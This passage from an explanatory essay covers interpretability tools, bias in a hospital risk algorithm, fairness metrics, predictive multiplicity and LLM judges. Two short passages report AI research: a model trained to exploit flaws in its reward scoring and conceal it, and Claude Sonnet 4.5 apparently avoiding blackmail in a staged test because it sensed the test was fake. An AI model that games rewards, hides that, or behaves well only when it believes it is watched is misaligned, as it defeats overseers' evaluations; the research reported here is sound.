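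Interventions can also mislead researchers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample, due to Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit changes the output as predicted but suggests the wrong mechanism. Suppose one part of a network contains information about a concept but has no effect on the output, while another part could affect the output but is normally inactive. An edit that involves both parts at once can carry the information from the first to the second, changing the output by a route that the network never used before the edit. Conversely, if a network has two routes to the same answer, removing the one it normally uses may change nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it.

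### Words that a model could produce next

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which is simpler to use. Instead of training a new set of features, it uses the words in the model's own vocabulary as labels. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer $\ell$ it has a list of numbers $h_{\ell,t}$ for each position $t$ in the text, and it calculates the next word from the last layer's list. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a tiny change in an intermediate list would change the final lists at the same position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

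$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an intermediate list by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranking of words. The top words are those that the list would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point, though they need not appear in the output. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the ranking although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

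The lens picks out patterns that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space. According to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, the J-space makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers removed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

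In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Information can therefore affect what a model does without passing through the part that the lens can read. If a model had learned to lower loan scores automatically for applicants with foreign names, the lens might show nothing unusual.

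Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the research at Anthropic's invitation. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), he reports that his team reproduced several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced by the evidence that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and considers the lens a rough approximation to it. He also raises another possible explanation for experiments like the one with the spider. In a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, "France" and "Paris" might share a general pattern of Frenchness, so that changing one would also change the other. If so, swapping the country should work about as well as swapping the capital. In Anthropic's results, swapping the country worked much better in the middle layers, but in some of the prompts Nanda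 tried on Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well.

A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the lens did worse on GPT-2 than an older, simpler method. The small sample probably doesn't explain the failure. The test used 30 text sequences at first and then 150, compared with about a thousand in the original, but Nanda notes that ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand in Anthropic's own checks. GPT-2 is very small and old by current standards, so the result may only mean that the lens needs a more capable model.

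### What an auditor could do with these tools

Suppose a bank uses a language model to score letters from loan applicants, and an auditor with full access to the model suspects that it penalises foreign names. She could run the Jacobian lens on some letters to see whether words for nationalities appear, or look for features that respond to foreign names. If she found any, she could suppress them and see whether the scores changed. She would then have a specific hypothesis, which she could check without these tools by changing only the name in a letter. Nanda recommends much the same use of the lens, which he thinks is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for confirming them. He expects it to miss some concepts and show others that are not there.

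Researchers have already used these tools to find things that a model's output does not reveal. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and to keep quiet about doing so. One feature that represented these flaws was active in all 100 short chats they tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of the 100 when they gave the model the same text without the chat format. When they suppressed this and related features, the probability of one odd habit, adding an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written, fell from about 48% to 12%. But they knew beforehand what kind of goal to look for, which an auditor usually would not.

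Anthropic's researchers used the Jacobian lens to question the result of a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail in a staged scenario that gave it an incentive to, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked high in the lens while it processed the scenario. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to those words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. If it behaved well partly because it had detected that the scenario was staged, the test does not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere. Nanda is more cautious about this experiment, because suppressing a pattern may only make the model less likely to write certain words, which would affect what it writes next.

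None of this lets an auditor certify that a model is free of a problem. If she finds no feature for foreign names, the autoencoder may have split the concept among several features or merged it into a more specific one. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that an inactive feature therefore does not mean the information is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss computations that matter for safety, so a search that finds nothing should reassure us only slightly.

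The auditor also needs access to the model's internals, which even the bank may not have if it rents the model from a supplier. When circuit tracing works, a trained person usually needs one or two hours to work out roughly how the model handled a single prompt, and longer to test that explanation. The auditor could study a handful of disputed letters this way, but not every decision the bank makes.

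Even knowing exactly how a network works would not settle whether the bank should use it. We know everything about the network with 21 parameters, including that a pay rise of 5,000 does not improve its assessment of a man who earns 40,000 and owes 30,000. The bank would still have to find out whether such people are no more likely to repay after a rise, and decide whether it is willing to treat them that way.

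## Where human choices enter a learned judgement

Training set the parameters of the bank's model, but people chose what it would predict, which records it would learn from, what would count as an error and what the bank would do with the score. These choices can matter more to an applicant than anything that happens during training.

### The target

Often an institution has no record of what it cares about, so developers train the model to predict something else. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial models to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these models score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and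 colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, which its developers had trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. Unusually for outsiders, they had the model's inputs, outputs and target, as well as records of the patients' later health. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, while white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, anaemia and high blood pressure.

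Yet the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this gap exists partly because poverty makes care harder to reach, and partly because of mistrust and doctors' prejudices. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

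To isolate the effect of the target, they trained three new models that differed only in what each predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
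| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding the patients the other two were trained to find, but the Black share of the group nearly doubled from the first target to the last. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. The new target reduced the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, from 48,772 to 7,758, a fall of 84%.

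Obermeyer and colleagues don't regard cost as an unreasonable target, since one purpose of the programme was to save money. Someone who mainly wanted to help the sickest patients would choose a different target, and we cannot tell from patient data which aim is better. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It depends on diagnoses, so it probably still underestimates how sick people are when they seldom see a doctor.

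### Labels and inputs

After choosing a target, somebody has to record its value, or *label*, for every past case. The bank has to decide whether a borrower who paid one instalment a week late repaid "on time". It also has no labels for the people it refused, so the model learns only from applicants the bank accepted.

In criminal justice, developers want to predict who will commit another crime, but their records usually show whom the police arrested again, so uneven policing can distort the labels as well as the inputs. Hiring models have a similar problem when they learn from supervisors' ratings, which may reflect prejudice. A model that matches such labels perfectly can still reproduce their bias, and testing it against more labels from the same source won't reveal the problem.

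Developers often try to prevent discrimination by leaving race or sex out of the inputs, and the hospital's model did not use race. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness" and explains why it often fails. The number of previous offences, for example, may reflect biased policing, and an address can make a person's race easy to guess.

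Kusner and Loftus recommend that developers draw up a causal model, which sets out what influences what, and use it to ask whether the output would change if the person had belonged to a different group. They admit that many causal models can fit the same data, so developers also need experiments and expert knowledge. The right causal model might show that "years in the current job" partly reflects sex, because more women than men have recently returned to work after caring for children. The bank would still have to decide whether that input is a fair reason to lower someone's score.

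### The loss function

The previous section called the quantity that training reduces the error, $L$. Its formula is the *loss function*, and developers choose that too. The standard loss function for yes-or-no outcomes penalises mistakes in both directions equally. But suppose the bank is particularly afraid of bad loans, so its developers triple the penalty for every past borrower who did not repay. Among applicants of whom a share $p$ repay, the score $s$ with the lowest average loss is then

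$$s = \frac{p}{p + 3(1-p)}$$

For a group in which 71% of people repay, this gives a score of 0.45 instead of 0.71. The score is no longer a probability of repayment, so a clerk who still reads it as one will badly underestimate how likely they are to repay.

A loss function can also express scientific knowledge. Andrews (2025) gives the example in *The Immortal Science of ML* of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its developers gave substantial weight to whether the protein's parts faced the right way, and during later training they penalised shapes that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds.

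### The threshold

A probability does not say what to do. Suppose a court wants to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. It can make two mistakes, a false alarm, which costs $C_F$, and a miss, which costs $C_M$. Correct decisions cost nothing. If a defendant's probability of reoffending is $q$, flagging him has an average cost of $(1-q)C_F$, because it is a mistake only if he would not have reoffended. Not flagging him has an average cost of $qC_M$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when $qC_M > (1-q)C_F$, which we can rearrange as

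$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the court flags a defendant who scored 0.35. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the court doesn't flag him, even though the evidence about him is the same.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At a ratio of 2.6, a court would flag people whose predicted risk of reoffending is above 28%. At a ratio of 15, the threshold falls to about 6%, so the court would flag people even at scores where about 94 in 100 would not reoffend.

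A high score is good for the bank, so it lends above the threshold. A threshold of 0.75 makes sense if a bad loan costs three times as much as refusing a good borrower. The bank would normally count only its own costs. If it also counted what a wrongful refusal costs the borrower, and decided that a bad loan was only twice as costly as a wrongful refusal, the threshold would fall to 0.67. The loan applicant, who scored 0.71, would then get the loan.

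The bank could also build this weighing of costs into the training by tripling the penalty for errors on borrowers who default. Applicants in a group where 75% repay would then get a score of 0.5. If the model fits the data well, lending above 0.5 leads to the same decisions as lending above 0.75 with the ordinary loss function. But a manager who saw only the score and the threshold might think that the bank treated both mistakes equally.

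### Which errors to equalise

Even with one threshold for everybody, a model can make different mistakes about different groups. Chouldechova considers two standards of fairness for models that predict reoffending. *Predictive parity* requires the share of flagged people who reoffend, called the predictive value, to be the same in every group. *Error rate balance* requires every group to have the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flags) and the same miss rate (the share of reoffenders whom it doesn't flag).

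To see how these quantities are related, take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, so that $pN$ of them reoffend. If the miss rate is $m$, the model correctly flags $pN(1-m)$ people. If the predictive value is $v$, there are $(1-v)/v$ false flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the $(1-p)N$ people who don't reoffend gives

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m)$$

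If two groups have the same predictive value $v$ and miss rate $m$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false flags or flags nobody who reoffends. In the following example, both groups have $v = 0.6$ and $m = 0.35$.

| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 195 | 195 |
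| Non-reoffenders | 300 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 130 | 130 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The model makes 130 false flags in each group, but group A has far fewer non-reoffenders, so a non-reoffender in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Suppose the developers lowered group A's false positive rate to 19% without missing more reoffenders. Then 78% of flagged people in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, so a flag would indicate a higher risk in group A. This is how the two sides in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, could both cite correct statistics.

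Returning the decision to human judges would not remove the conflict. Johnson points out in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that the result applies to any way of making decisions, because it depends only on how many decisions are right and how many are wrong. Johnson thinks people who want equal false positive rates are making an argument about the risk of error, that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous does so much harm that courts should demand more certainty before applying that label.

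Neither of Chouldechova's two standards corrects for biased labels. If the police arrest members of group A more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from the police. For this reason, Johndrow and Lum (2019), whose method Johnson discusses, adjusted a model so that its predictions had the same distribution for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova finds it hard to justify requiring equal shares of each group to be flagged when predicting reoffending. Arrest records alone cannot show whether the difference in recorded base rates reflects a real difference in conduct. If it does, flagging equal shares means flagging some lower-risk people in one group and passing over higher-risk people in the other. If the difference comes entirely from the police, flagging equal shares corrects a mistake in the data.

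### Learning without theory

Some people hope that machine learning will let scientists draw conclusions from data without relying on their own preconceptions. Andrews calls this the *theory-free ideal*, where "theory" includes any knowledge or conception of the subject. Andrews argues that no method can achieve it, because records of past cases alone never determine what will happen in a new one.

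Suppose a bank has records of four borrowers, with one, two, three and four years in their jobs, and all four repaid. It has to predict whether a fifth borrower, with five years, will repay. If every possible pattern of outcomes is equally likely, the fifth borrower repays in exactly half of the patterns that fit the records. The records help only if the bank assumes something more, such as that similar borrowers behave similarly. The *no free lunch theorems* generalize this point. If all possible learning problems are given equal weight, no learning algorithm does better on new cases than any other. Andrews acknowledges that the philosophical implications of the theorems are disputed.

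Andrews also thinks that people who believe they are working without theory do worse science. For example, data on gene activity in single cells can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so researchers often compress them into a two-dimensional picture and look for clusters of similar cells. Some defend the method as free of human bias. When Chari and Pachter (2021) tested it on a shape they already knew, the picture hid the original structure and showed groupings that did not exist. Chari and Pachter recommended deciding in advance which features of the data to preserve. AlphaFold's developers, by contrast, built knowledge of proteins into the data, the network design and the loss function, and Andrews credits their success to this.

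The general argument is convincing, partly because "theory" covers so much that hardly any research could do without it. The claim that denying theory leads to worse science needs more evidence than a contrast between one great success and one failure, though Andrews does mention a similar failure in neuroscience.

### Learning without values

An assumption such as "similar borrowers behave similarly" is not a moral or political one. A defender of the value-free ideal can therefore accept Andrews's argument and still say that developers should choose their assumptions only for accuracy, simplicity, consistency and similar scientific virtues. Johnson gives two arguments that even a superhuman engineer, free of commercial pressure and self-interest, could not build a useful algorithm this way.

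Johnson argues, following Helen Longino, that we cannot cleanly separate scientific virtues from social values. Simplicity can conflict with attention to differences between people, and which we should prefer depends on what we are trying to do. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that many women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, which left some unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson says researchers had treated the male body as the standard case because it kept the theory simple, and that this choice carried a social hierarchy into their science.

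No study can check every difference between people, and somebody had to decide that a difference between men and women was worth looking for. So a commitment to accuracy would not have been enough to correct the theory behind the dose, even if, as a defender could reply, that theory was false. Johnson makes a similar point about loss functions, which are supposed to reflect how bad a mistake would be in the real world. How bad it would be depends on what people care about.

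The other argument, from Rudner, is that how much evidence we need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Johnson compares two programs that recognise human shapes. An accuracy of 70% might be acceptable if the program switches on office lights, but not if it has to stop a car from hitting pedestrians. So even an engineer who aims only at accuracy has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner by saying that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. This answer seems to suit risk scores very well. On this view, values belong only in the use of a score. Rudner had anticipated the answer and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct, which is also a risk. Jeffrey's defenders deny that having a degree of confidence means accepting anything. Johnson leaves this dispute open and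 grants that machines may come closer than people to the ideal reasoner Jeffrey's answer assumes. But Johnson says that most learned algorithms also classify people and automate decisions, so the defence would cover very few of them. The defence also doesn't answer Longino's argument.

The hospital model supports Jeffrey's view only in part. It forecast costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients, so a defender could say that the hospital's only mistake was to use the forecast as a measure of need. But the developers had built the model to find patients for care programmes, and no single threshold for all patients could have improved their ranking. Separating the score from its use works best for the threshold, which a user can change without retraining the model, and much less well for the target and the loss function.

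If Johnson is right, learned judgements cannot be objective in the sense of being independent of anyone's values, but they can still be objective in other ways. The bank can apply the same model and threshold to everybody, and critics can challenge the values behind them if the bank discloses those values. Johnson approves of methods that clearly mark where an ethical decision is to be made, such as Johndrow and Lum's, which leaves the choice of fairness standard to policymakers and ethicists. Andrews takes no side on whether science can be free of values, but reports the argument that denying the influence of values makes those values harder to criticise.

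Stating a value is only a start, because Longino's definition of objectivity requires that criticism be able to change the result, as it did when the manufacturer of the hospital model worked on a new target. Those critics had data that outsiders rarely get and a manufacturer willing to cooperate. Johnson wants institutions to provide such scrutiny routinely, perhaps through review boards like those that approve research on human subjects.

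### Requiring neutrality from language models

The United States government has tried to make objectivity a condition of buying language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order set out two principles, according to the legal publication Lawfare. *Truth-seeking* emphasises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. *Ideological neutrality* calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". According to Government Executive (2025), models must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

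*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025, explains how to carry out the order. Federal agencies must include the principles in new contracts for language models and, where practicable, add them to existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), dated 8 May, explains how the department's contracting officers are to apply the memo and remains in effect until the department rescinds it.

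The guidance is milder than the order's title suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance requires vendors to tell agencies how they build, train and modify their models, but doesn't ban any particular model. Exceptions include the Defense Department's national security systems and models under free, open-source licences. Vendors also have to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*.

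A developer might measure political bias by writing pairs of opposing requests, such as one for an essay in favour of higher tariffs and one for an essay against them. It could then compare the length, argument quality and hedging of the answers, and how often the model refuses. This would detect a model that writes a persuasive essay for one side but lectures the user when asked to argue the other. But people still have to choose the topics, decide which requests are true opposites, grade the answers and decide how large a difference counts as bias. If another language model grades the answers, it may have the same biases as the model it grades.

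The two principles can also conflict. If a user asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism, a model that gives both answers equal support would do well on a simple test of even-handedness but mislead the user, because the evidence is strongly against a link. Developers could avoid this by testing even-handedness only on questions where reasonable people disagree about values or the evidence is unsettled. Somebody would then have to choose those questions, and political opponents often disagree about which ones qualify.

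## When equally good models judge the same case differently

Choosing a target, a set of records, a loss function and a threshold does not determine a single model. Suppose the bank's model is a neural network, and the bank retrains it on the same records, changing only the arbitrary starting values. The new network is as accurate as the old one, but it gives the loan applicant a score of 0.77 instead of 0.71. The threshold is 0.75, so she now gets the loan, although neither her circumstances nor the bank's policy has changed.

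This is *predictive multiplicity*, in which similarly accurate models give the same person different outputs. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a case like hers as a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase it takes from a 2022 article. The bank cannot defend its refusal by saying that it used the most accurate model, because an equally accurate model would have accepted her.

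Researchers call the collection of nearly equally good models the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. If $L(h)$ is the share of cases that model $h$ gets wrong and $h^*$ is the best model of a given kind, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{h : L(h)\le L(h^*)+\epsilon\}$$

If the best model is wrong about 30% of people and the margin $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model of that kind that is wrong about at most 31%. Nobody can list the whole set for a large network, so researchers usually study a sample.

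### How much disagreement accuracy allows

Suppose two models make yes-or-no predictions about the same 100 people, and each is right for 70 of them. If both are wrong about the same 30 people, they agree about everyone. If they have no errors in common, they disagree about 60 people, because each model's 30 mistakes are cases that the other gets right. Each error they share lowers that number by two. We can therefore infer very little from their accuracy about how often they agree.

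For a single person, we can measure agreement by *self-consistency*, the chance that two models drawn at random give that person the same output. Cooper and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 for models that one procedure trains on different samples of the data. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extend it to any finite set of $K$ models:

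$$SC(x)=\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[h_i(x)=h_j(x)] = 1-\frac{r(K-r)}{\binom{K}{2}}$$

The sum counts the pairs of models that agree about person $x$, and $r$ is the number of models that are wrong about that person. If seven of ten models correctly approve an applicant and three refuse her, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree and the other 24 agree, so her self-consistency is 24/45, or about 0.53.

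Singh and Castillo also work out how low the average self-consistency can go for a given error rate. Disagreement is greatest when the models spread their errors as evenly as possible over the people. Let $\mu$ be the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and $\delta$ the fractional part of $\mu$. Then

$$\text{average } SC \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{\binom{K}{2}}$$

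For two models that are each wrong about 30% of people, $\mu$ is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.4, which matches the 60 disagreements above. For ten such models, the minimum is 0.53. At that minimum, three of the ten models are wrong about each person, so everyone is in the position of the applicant with seven approvals and three refusals.

### Predicting reoffending in Catalonia

Real models may agree much more than this. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. It combines 20 fixed facts, such as age at first offence, with 23 that can change, such as education. Thresholds turn the result into low, medium or high risk, and prison staff use these levels in evaluations that inform decisions on parole and prison conditions.

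Singh and Castillo had records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, but they first had to work out who had reoffended. Under the Catalan definition, a reoffender is someone who commits a crime within five years of release and goes back to prison to serve a sentence for it. Going back to prison is not enough, because courts are slow and some people return for a crime they committed before their first term. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of its labels and explained the mistakes, and the program was revised until its labels matched theirs. These labels avoided the problems of using arrests.

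They then trained simple models that add up whole-number points for each fact and flag anyone whose total reaches a threshold. Unfavourable facts could add points but never subtract them, so progress in rehabilitation could not raise a score. They found 78 models with error rates within one percentage point of the lowest they had found and similarly small differences in error rates between groups.

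For the 1,881 people released in 2019, two of these models drawn at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time. At an error rate of 35%, about that of the simple models before the search, agreement could have been as low as 54% under the formula above. The 78 models gave widely different points for the same fact, so they were not near-copies. They agreed because they were mostly wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements on the models may also have reduced disagreement.

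Still, the models all agreed on only 70% of people, which leaves more than 500 whom some models flagged and others cleared. Most of these people had totals close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, so that one favourable model is enough to clear someone. They cite the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. They also describe the policy as a built-in appeal, because inmates rarely have the information to show that an equally good model would have cleared them.

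| Method, people released in 2019 | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Simple models before the search (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk among the 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

RisCanvi's accuracy is misleading because about 71% of these people did not reoffend, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been equally accurate. Compared with the simple models, the lowest-risk policy avoids about 200 false flags but misses about 77 more reoffenders, or roughly 2.6 fewer false flags per extra miss. The lowest estimate Chouldechova cites is that a miss is 2.6 times as bad as a false flag, and at that ratio the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. At higher ratios the policy does more harm than good. Deciding whether to adopt it therefore requires the same weighing of errors as choosing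 a threshold.

When Singh and Castillo gave equal weight to accuracy on reoffenders and on non-reoffenders, the policy did better than averaging the models or picking one at random for each person. They acknowledge that one reason for this has little to do with multiplicity. The training data contained too many reoffenders, because for the most recent years they could already identify people who had reoffended but could not yet confirm that anyone had not. The policy lowers everyone's score, which partly corrects for this. The result also depends on how many models the search finds, because adding a model can increase the number of people cleared but never reduce it.

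### Diagnoses that depend on a random number

Singh and Castillo conclude that multiplicity was limited in their case, but Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, call it pervasive in medicine. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50. The networks in each group had the same design and data, and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best one in their group, so choosing the network with the highest test score would have been close to choosing at random.

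The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The blood cell networks had about 12,000 training images and were 99% accurate, while the ultrasound networks had only 546 training images. In Catalonia, the models did not all agree for 30% of people, which is well within this range, so the two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers.

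Better models agree more often. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger network on the ultrasound images, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images with a unanimous verdict rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and the share of unanimous verdicts hardly changed, but some patients lost a stable diagnosis while others gained one.

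A bank that trains only one network cannot tell whether the loan applicant's refusal was arbitrary in this sense. It would have to train others, though perhaps not very many. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small sets of models gave estimates close to those from a set of about two million, as long as the small sets varied both the training data and the settings. The number of good models is by itself a poor guide to how much they disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the sources of randomness that produced the most good models did not produce the most conflict between them.

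### Language models as judges

Even a single language model can give different verdicts on the same material. Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, and a bank might similarly ask which of two application letters is stronger. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that such judges tend to favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they generated it themselves.

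Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated many of these tests on newer systems. They made a change that should not matter, measured the share of verdicts that changed, and subtracted the share that changed when they sent the same request twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026. They also tested eight *typed decision models*, which are much cheaper and return a probability for each option without writing text. Order affected all eight and changed 24 verdicts in 100 for one of them.

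The leading models are therefore nearly free of the best-known bias, though other models are not. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the stronger judges it tested still changed 12–15% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Some high figures may also come from how researchers read the verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) looked at cases in which a judge did not begin its reply with a verdict. Swapping the answers changed 47.5% of these verdicts when the judge wrote out its reply, but 89.7% when the researchers forced a verdict from the first word.

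If a judge's verdict changes when the order of a pair is swapped, that is a useful sign that the verdict may be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the four judges' verdicts matched the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs where order made no difference, but on only 47–51% of pairs where it did, which is about chance.

The same model can also change its verdict when a question is repeated or the instructions are reworded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the same model's majority verdict. A few questions caused most of these disagreements, since the median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority in a quarter of the cases tested, but this test used only ten questions, and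 Yagubyan had deliberately chosen answers of similar quality. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested repeated 91–98% of their verdicts on a varied set of questions.

It is harder to tell whether judges favour their own writing, because a model that prefers its own answer may be right, and on a hard question it may pick a bad answer regardless of who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks a similarly inferior one from an equally capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the same problem of separating bias from quality for judges that assess models of their own family. Lukassen and colleagues found that merely labelling an answer with a famous model's name biased three of the typed decision models but none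 of the 2026 language models.

Tone now has a larger effect than order. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language models. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. The typed decision models and the language models tended to change their verdicts on the same requests, which suggests that a second judge would often have made the same mistake.

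### What agreement proves

Agreement among independent judges is one of the five meanings of "objective", and it can be strong evidence. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 90% of the time. By the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, adding more independent judges who are better than chance brings the majority's probability of being right closer and closer to 100%.

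Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families. In the main test, the models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Some items were harder for all the models, but this explained only a small part of the gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

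A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

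Other panels give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared five small open models, each given two styles of instruction, with three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and instructions to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent votes |
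|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

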